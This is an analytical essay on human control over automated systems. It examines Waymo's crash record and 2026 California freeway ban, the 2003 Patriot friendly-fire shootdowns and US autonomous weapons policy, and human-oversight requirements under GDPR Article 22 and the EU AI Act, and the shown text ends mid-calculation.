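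The human crash rate varies much more between cities than Waymo's does, so each city's reduction depends heavily on how well Waymo has estimated the human rate there. IIHS researchers checked the comparison using a different method. They read the reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and minor incidents, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

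The injury figure is very close to Waymo's. But for all reportable crashes, IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a slight increase in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco result is a reason to trust the overall figure more than those for individual cities, though it isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 90% because it covers an earlier period and includes crashes without injuries. IIHS also relied on Waymo's count of miles driven.

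In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) interviewed Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reimer objects that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may not reflect how today's cars perform. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting them by software version would leave too few miles per version for reliable statistics. Both points are reasonable, so a new version could be worse in some respect for some time before the crash rate showed it.

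The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too little on freeways to compare its cars with human drivers there. This is the most important limit for judging the events of November 2026.

### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. In June it sent federal regulators a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. It gradually resumed the rides from late July, after making corrections.

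On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as the public service. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists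 these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin.

Waymo said the episodes caused no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV saw a recurring problem that earlier corrections had not solved. Before it reopens the freeways, it wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no date for a decision. Waymo was still driving on city streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

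The ban is consistent with the crash figures, which leave out freeways and count only crashes, so a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone does not affect them. But road workers may be on foot inside a closure, and a car travelling at freeway speed could easily kill one. In the earlier calculation, L is therefore very large, and a few incidents without injuries are little evidence of how likely the next one is to be fatal. The DMV had good reason to act before anyone was hurt, especially since Waymo had already tried to fix the problem.

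The cars had trouble with particular tasks, but the DMV restricted a whole type of road, the freeway. Shneiderman's division by task would have been hard to enforce, because a car cannot hand a construction zone over to a person if it fails to recognise the zone, and a Waymo has no driver to take over. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids both problems but also prevents many journeys that would have been uneventful. The DMV left city streets open. Roadworks and police cars are also common there, but mistakes usually happen at lower speeds.

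### Did human control disappear or move?

Waymo's record is evidence against part of Shneiderman's advice. He wrote that letting people decide how much control to have over specific driving tasks is "far safer" than aiming for full automation. Waymo's cars give passengers almost no such control, yet on city streets they have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

A defender of Shneiderman could answer that the average driver is the wrong comparison, because some drivers are drunk, tired or using old cars. His approach would put an attentive driver in a car with modern safety features. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But it cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, which compared claims involving Waymo's cars with claims involving human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over about 25 million miles,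 Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury. This comparison is fairer because newer cars have better safety features, although they do not necessarily give drivers the kind of control Shneiderman recommends. His claim could still be true of the best possible assisted car, but the available evidence favours Waymo on the streets where it operates.

Shneiderman's view of emergency vehicles has held up better. In 2020 he listed construction zones and police guidance among the special cases that would require suitable human controls, and Waymo's cars failed in both. This supports his judgement about which tasks are difficult, but it doesn't show that a person must always perform them, and the DMV has not asked Waymo to put drivers back in its cars permanently. Full human control makes more sense as a starting point that a company can move away from once it has shown that its software can do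 the task. Waymo has not yet shown this on freeways, and putting specialists behind the wheel there returns control to people while it tries.

Another possible defence is that human control has moved away from the driver. Shneiderman expected drivers to need less control eventually, as regional centres took over supervising thousands of cars, tracked near misses and changed speeds to suit the weather. Reimer points out that a Waymo depends on many people "behind the scenes". *Towards a Human Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* distinguishes between looking at how tasks are divided between one driver and one machine, and looking at how a larger network of people and machines works together. A Waymo has almost no human control by the first approach but much more by the second.

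The table applies Shneiderman's time frames to both an airliner and a Waymo.

| Time frame | Airliner | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Automatic engine controls | Software |
| Minutes | Pilots | Software, with information from remote staff if it asks |
| Hours | Ground controllers and airline managers | Passengers choose destinations, and Waymo decides where its cars can go |
| Weeks | Airline managers | Waymo approves new software, and regulators can restrict permits |

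People still have considerable control of driverless cars over longer periods, but very little from minute to minute. This differs from an airliner, and saying that control has moved could hide the difference. Every machine has an owner and most have a regulator, so if having them counted as high human control, Shneiderman's advice would rule out almost nothing. It is more useful to ask what each person could have done about the incidents in November.

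The company could change the software, but its earlier corrections had not kept the cars out of construction zones. The DMV could stop the repeated entries, and did so six days after three cars entered the closure on Route 101, but it could not have stopped those three cars. Remote staff might have helped if the cars had contacted them, though Potter's account does not mention any contact. On Interstate 280, a patrol officer intervened in time, but could control the car only by driving in front of it.

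This division of control seems to work well for ordinary driving, because the software rarely needs correcting within seconds and the people in charge can improve it over months. It works badly in rare situations that the software misinterprets. For these, Waymo needs either software that detects when it may be misinterpreting a situation or a quick way for someone else to stop the car. Police officers and road workers are good candidates because they are present and can see the danger, but a stop control that anyone nearby could use would also let people interfere with the cars.

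Regulators also need information to exercise the control they have gained. US companies must report crashes involving their self-driving cars, but not how many miles the cars travel. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies. David Harkey, its president, said the present system is not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars expand on a large scale. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would be an easy improvement, and requiring reports of near misses would help regulators find problems like those in the construction zones before they cause injuries.

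## Weapons: human judgement when there is little time to decide

The crew of an air defence system may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, and they cannot undo a shot at the wrong aircraft. In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman treats such weapons in two ways that seem to conflict. He puts defensive weapons in the region of rapid action, where people have no time to intervene, but he also blames "excessive autonomy" for the US Army's Patriot air defence system shooting down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

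### What the Patriot crews saw

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software and destroys them with interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale differ in the same way.

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet began descending towards an air base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot's software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both airmen on the jet.

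Several safeguards had failed. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough for a descending jet to match.

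The ministry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the time at under ten seconds, but the ministry's figure is probably better because its inquiry had statements from US witnesses. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US investigators found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

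Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a Patriot fired. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this safeguard failed about ten days later. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its interceptor, searching for a missile that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

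Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the board was judging with hindsight. He doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

Between these two incidents, a Patriot's radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot, not an automated system, mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt.

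### A rare error and an even rarer enemy

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. Over 30 days there, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

As a simplified example, suppose the software recognises every enemy missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. In Iraq it would have reported nine real missiles and about two false ones, so 2 in 11 of its targets would have been friendly, the same share as in the actual US Patriot engagements. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles during the same number of flights, only about 0.2% of the targets would have been friendly. An operator should therefore trust the same software much less when there are few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

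This largely resolves the conflict in Shneiderman's paper. He reserves the region of rapid action for tasks that engineers understand well, and distinguishing missiles from friendly jets in crowded airspace was not one of them. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated much lower, where the sky was more crowded and the software was more likely to misclassify an object. Whether full automation is necessary or excessive therefore depends on the setting in which a weapon is used.

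Ding (2024), who studied military accidents involving software, looks for the cause much earlier, in Patriot's development. The identification equipment had already performed poorly in training exercises. Ding argues that the Army and its main contractor developed Patriot in a fixed sequence of stages, so operators tested it only when redesigning it had become too expensive. This explains why known faults survived until the war, though the crews' training still helps explain why they acted on the equipment's results.

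After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took over authority to fire every Patriot, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to request permission. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later taught crews to question the software's classifications and increased oversight of decisions to fire. But crews made similar mistakes in a 2006 test of new software, so neither the software nor the training had solved the problem.

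### Where the Pentagon draws the line

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

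The directive sets no minimum amount of human judgement. The US government told UN delegates in 2018 that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon for a particular purpose in a particular place may therefore meet the requirement without approving each target.

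Other rules make the requirement more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists requirements for realistic testing, for training in the weapon's limitations and for displays that trained operators can easily understand. The training of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably not have met the training requirement, because it did not focus on recognising false alarms.

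The directive also requires senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to give some weapons a special review. They must approve each weapon before formal development starts and again before the military fields it. The table shows how this applies to the main types.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | No |
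| Supervised defence of a staffed base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | No, if it targets objects such as missiles and not people |
| Other autonomous weapons that use lethal force | The weapon | Yes, unless the deputy defence secretary waives it for urgent military need |

The directive also has exemptions for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and for some non-lethal weapons that target equipment. Exempt weapons must still meet its other requirements.

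A Patriot defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt from senior review. The exemption is reasonable in a massed attack, when waiting for approval could get people killed. But the exemption depends on the weapon's purpose and supervision, and the Patriot accidents depended just as much on the number of friendly aircraft nearby. Without a senior review, the military has to discover that kind of danger through ordinary testing and training, which did not prevent the accidents in 2003.

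According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite of the directive added a working group and a flowchart for officials, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on these weapons, objects that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. It also wants the Pentagon to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent.

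The 2023 version was still in force in early 2026. On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid revision could shorten testing and reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the update should cover software that chooses targets and assigns drones to attack them, as well as the drones themselves. If reviewers examined only the drone, they could miss the software that made the most important decision.

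### What would make human control meaningful?

Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase is meant to exclude cases where a person technically approves an attack but cannot properly judge it. It has no agreed definition, and governments disagree about whether to put it into law.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons if there were limits on their targets, location, duration and scale, and a person could intervene. The ICRC reasons that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The laws of war require attackers to judge whether a target is military and whether the expected harm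 to civilians would be excessive. That judgement may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. In 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General renewed their call for international rules "with even greater urgency", as PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports.

A record number of states now support negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). A treaty's main advantage over national policy is that a government cannot rewrite it alone, as the United States can with Directive 3000.09. But a treaty binds only the states that join, and those with the most advanced weapons may stay out. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, describes both the United States and China as abandoning earlier efforts to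 restrain military AI.

The United States prefers its own phrase about human judgement and argues that the existing laws of war already apply. Its best argument is that more direct control does not always make an attack more accurate or lawful. The USS Vincennes supports this. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Ding recounts that the ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacker. The display did not show directly whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads. The crew had about four minutes to decide and made the decision themselves.

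Russia also maintains that existing law is sufficient, and wants each state to choose its own methods of control. It objects that "meaningful human control" has no legal meaning. This criticism is fair, because states could sign a treaty containing the phrase and still disagree about which weapons it bans. But that is a reason to define the phrase, and leaving the choice to each state would allow almost anything. Russia also has an interest in the outcome, since CSIS considers Russia's V2U the closest any country has come to a fully autonomous drone.

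Patriot's history shows that an undefined rule may provide little real oversight. Hawley writes that air defence systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined. Officials insisted that they met it even when this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. The ICRC's approach is more useful than a general phrase because an inspector could check whether a weapon has limits on its area or duration much more easily than whether an operator exercised judgement.

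### The UN talks

Governments have discussed these questions for 13 years under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed a text after three years of work. Human Rights Watch called their report "significantly watered down" but thought it left room for stronger action.

*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The report adds that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and that Russia has also resisted binding rules. Because decisions require consensus, either country could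 still block a binding text.

### Limits, approval and abort

Before activating a weapon, people can limit what it may attack, where and for how long. They can also authorise a particular strike, or abort one after launch. The table shows how each of these controls worked in the Patriot incidents and whether it would be practical in a massed missile attack.

| Decision | Tornado | F/A-18 | Massed missile attack |
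|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits beforehand | Criteria for targets were too broad | Launchers were on standby, but batteries stayed in automatic mode | Practical |
| Authorise one strike | Patriot crew approved it, with about a minute to decide | Officer triggered it by mistake | Too slow for every missile |
| Abort | No abort reported | Army board thought it justified; Hawley blamed hindsight | Difficult for single shots, though a person could halt all firing |

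A massed attack mainly rules out approving every shot, because operators who tried could be overwhelmed. Hawley accepts this and supports automatic firing in that situation. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado had time to withhold approval, and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, but they lacked information and a reason to doubt the software. In cases like theirs, designers should improve the display and training before concluding that people can't decide fast enough.

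Poor communications can remove human control even when there is plenty of time. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and most depend on a continuous link to an operator. If the enemy jams that link, the operator can neither authorise an attack nor abort one. A drone that continues by itself must rely on limits its commander set before launch. The commander could instead have it abandon the attack if it loses contact, which preserves human control but makes jamming an effective defence.

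People can set limits in advance despite speed and jamming. In Iraq, commanders could have narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles to match the known Iraqi threat. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, a limit on area. A limit on duration could have helped too. Suppose Patriot units had been free to fire only during an hour around each of the nine missile attacks, or nine of the month's 720 hours. If flights were spread evenly over the month, the number exposed to a mistaken shot would have fallen from 41,000 to about 510. The units would have needed enough warning to switch on in time, and their radars would have been more vulnerable to real anti-radiation missiles for the rest of the month.

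Limits can also be wrong. The criteria in Patriot's software were too broad, for example, and a crew with seconds to act is unlikely to notice such an error. Limits become less reliable the longer a weapon operates, because civilians or friendly forces may enter an area that was empty when the commander approved it. A short time limit reduces this risk by making the commander decide again with newer information.

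## European law: decisions about people

A bank or benefits office usually has days to decide on a loan or claim, so lack of time is rarely a reason to leave people out of the decision. Two European laws set out which decisions need a person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts important decisions about individuals that a computer makes alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists sensitive uses of AI and requires companies to design systems for those uses so that people can oversee them.

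### Article 22, condition by condition

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treated the article as a ban in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. An organisation can therefore break it even if the person affected never objects. The ban applies only when three conditions are all met.

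There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court reads it broadly enough to include calculating a score.

The ban applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". The processing doesn't have to involve AI, so a simple program that rejects everyone below a fixed income could qualify. A person's involvement takes the decision outside the ban only if it is more than a token gesture, according to the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part was much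 more than symbolic.

The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's benefits has a legal effect. An explanatory note in the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers. A film recommendation would have neither effect.

An organisation can still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these safeguards for decisions that a law authorises, but the CJEU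 held that such a law must provide them too.

A lender can therefore have loan officers examine every application before the decision, which avoids the ban. Or it can let software decide alone under an exception and have staff reconsider a refusal when the applicant asks. If 10,000 people apply and 2% ask, staff have 200 cases to examine instead of 10,000 and can spend 50 times as long on each. But nobody reviews the mistakes that applicants do not challenge.

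### When does a credit score become the decision?

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA about a woman the court calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. OQ asked the agency to show her its data and erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions about contracts.

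The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The score then plays a determining role, even if a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

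The court was also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information the GDPR requires about the logic of automated decisions. The bank would have to give it but generally couldn't, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. OQ would then have had no explanation of the result, even though a person was involved in the decision.

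The judgment did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception covered it, and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements. The court had already doubted that national law authorised the scoring, because the relevant rule covered the use of scores but not their calculation.

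The CJEU set no percentage for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. How often its staff follow the score is useful evidence, but they may follow it because they independently reach the same conclusion. Suppose loan officers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 90 without seeing the score, it accounts for only 5 refusals, but if they would have refused 50, it accounts for 45. A bank could measure this effect by hiding the score from its officers in a random sample of cases. The judgment doesn't require such a test, but the results would be much better evidence of human involvement than a signature on each file.

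The CJEU considered trade secrecy again in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A company that considers some of this a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

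### Which systems the AI Act calls high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use, whether or not a person makes the final decision. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and the justice system and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and calculating credit scores that lenders can use to refuse someone a loan. AI can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery.

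The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act gives four situations in which this can apply: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or does preparatory work.

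A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as finances, health or performance at work. Most software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers does this, so it does not qualify. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments to the Act simplified the registration requirement but did not remove it.

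In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. The law firm Freshfields says that under the draft, human involvement can't by itself stop a system from being high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. Human involvement may still help a provider argue that the system has only a limited or preparatory role. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reads the draft as treating several small models that together influence a listed decision as one system. That would prevent a provider from avoiding the rules by splitting up the work, much as the CJEU prevented SCHUFA and the banks from escaping the duty to explain a decision by dividing it between them.

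Article 22 therefore gives an organisation a reason to add a person to the process and describe that person's role as generously as it can. Under the AI Act, adding a person usually doesn't change whether the rules apply, and the organisation has to make the oversight effective. The table applies both laws to a benefits office.

| What the software does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates payments using fixed rules that people wrote | Applies if nobody checks the result, so a law must authorise it | Probably does not apply, because this is not AI |
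| Uses a trained model to refuse claims by itself | Applies, so a law must authorise it and provide safeguards | High-risk |
| Recommends refusals that a clerk approves without reading the file | Probably applies, because the clerk's role is nominal | High-risk |
| Recommends refusals that a clerk examines properly | Does not apply if the clerk really decides | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming letters by topic | Does not apply, because sorting has no significant effect | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |

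The payment calculation shows how much the definition of AI matters. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* confirms that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system. A mistake in a fixed formula can still leave thousands of people with too little money, and only the GDPR would require that office to have someone available to hear from them.

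### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results.
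- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The list requires more than having a person approve each result. The 737 MAX, for example, had a manual override but would have failed the requirement about understanding, because nobody had told pilots about MCAS before the first crash.

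Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item, because a clerk can know about the tendency and still accept a wrong recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that such rules specify the abilities an overseer needs but barely address whether anyone can exercise them at each decision. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate for overseers and no minimum time for each case.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a more specific rule for systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. No one may act on such an identification until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it.

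The word "separately" matters because a second checker who sees the first one's answer may catch fewer mistakes. Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match 100 visitors to a list of banned fans, and a checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. One checker would let 20 mistakes through. Two checkers making unrelated errors would let through only 4 (20% of 20). But if the second checker saw the first one's answers and accepted half of the mistakes, 10 would remain. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph may also make the same mistake without talking to each other.

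Requiring a second checker to agree also means rejecting more correct matches. If each checker independently rejects 10% of them, together they reject 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The rule therefore protects the person the system flags but misses some people on the list. That seems right for a stadium, where turning away an innocent visitor is probably worse than admitting one banned fan.

The Act drops the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match can lead to an arrest or affect an asylum claim, so the exception can apply in some of the cases where the check would be most valuable. Police may sometimes be unable to wait for a second officer, but a narrower exception, limited to emergencies and followed by a second check as soon as possible, would have dealt with that problem.

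### Who is responsible, and from when

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

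This division makes sense because the provider knows the software and the deployer knows the staff, but it also allows failures that neither side can see alone. A provider might test its screens with reviewers who spend ten minutes on each file, and an office might then expect its clerks to finish 60 files an hour. The override button would work, but a clerk with one minute per file would rarely find a reason to press it. The provider's instructions should state the time per case that its tests assumed, so that the office can compare it with its own.

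None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It cites late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

The duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2027 without Article 14 ever applying, although Article 22 of the GDPR still would. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

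Official advice on how to organise oversight is scarce. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying the Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. European standards bodies are writing technical standards, and systems built to them will be legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, so providers still have no official standard for effective oversight.

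### The UK and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", a test that EU authorities had set out only in guidance. In other respects it is more permissive. Organisations may automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the EU's three exceptions, provided they tell people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The general restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data. The United States has no equivalent federal law for private companies such as banks, but a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sets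 rules for federal agencies. AI counts as "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This is close to the CJEU's test for a credit score, and it does not depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. Agencies must train the people who operate such systems, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer human review and an appeal, although senior officials can waive these requirements.

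### Does the required person help?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined the assumption behind these laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found three main approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a computer, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

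Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people, including experts, are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output and at deciding when to override it. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy with superficial human involvement. Letting officials override the algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases, and they often choose the wrong ones. Explanations and training, the usual ways of making human involvement meaningful, have not reliably solved the problem.

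He argues that such policies can do harm as well as failing to help. A human reviewer can make a flawed algorithm seem safe, so an agency may adopt one that it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the reviewer.

Green's survey covers what policies require and doesn't measure what happened in the offices that followed them. Many of the studies he relies on were experiments that may not reflect an official's daily work. His evidence therefore better supports the criticism that lawmakers required oversight without evidence that it works than the claim that it never works.

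The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, later ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

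The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants prioritised their company's interests over fairness. The researchers found that overseers needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

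This is better evidence about the AI Act than a laboratory study of students, because the participants did the kinds of work that the Act lists. But it was an experiment, in which no real applicant lost a job or a loan. The participants also lacked some of what Article 14 requires, such as training in the system's limitations. The result gives reason to doubt that an overseer will notice discrimination unaided, but it doesn't show how much better a well-prepared one would do.

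There is also a statistical reason to expect the result. Discrimination is often a pattern across many decisions, while an overseer sees one at a time. Suppose a system approves 70% of men and 60% of equally qualified women. Each refusal may look reasonable, since the system also refuses many men. Even an overseer who remembered 100 applications from men and 100 from women could not be confident of the pattern. The standard error of the difference between the two approval rates would be:

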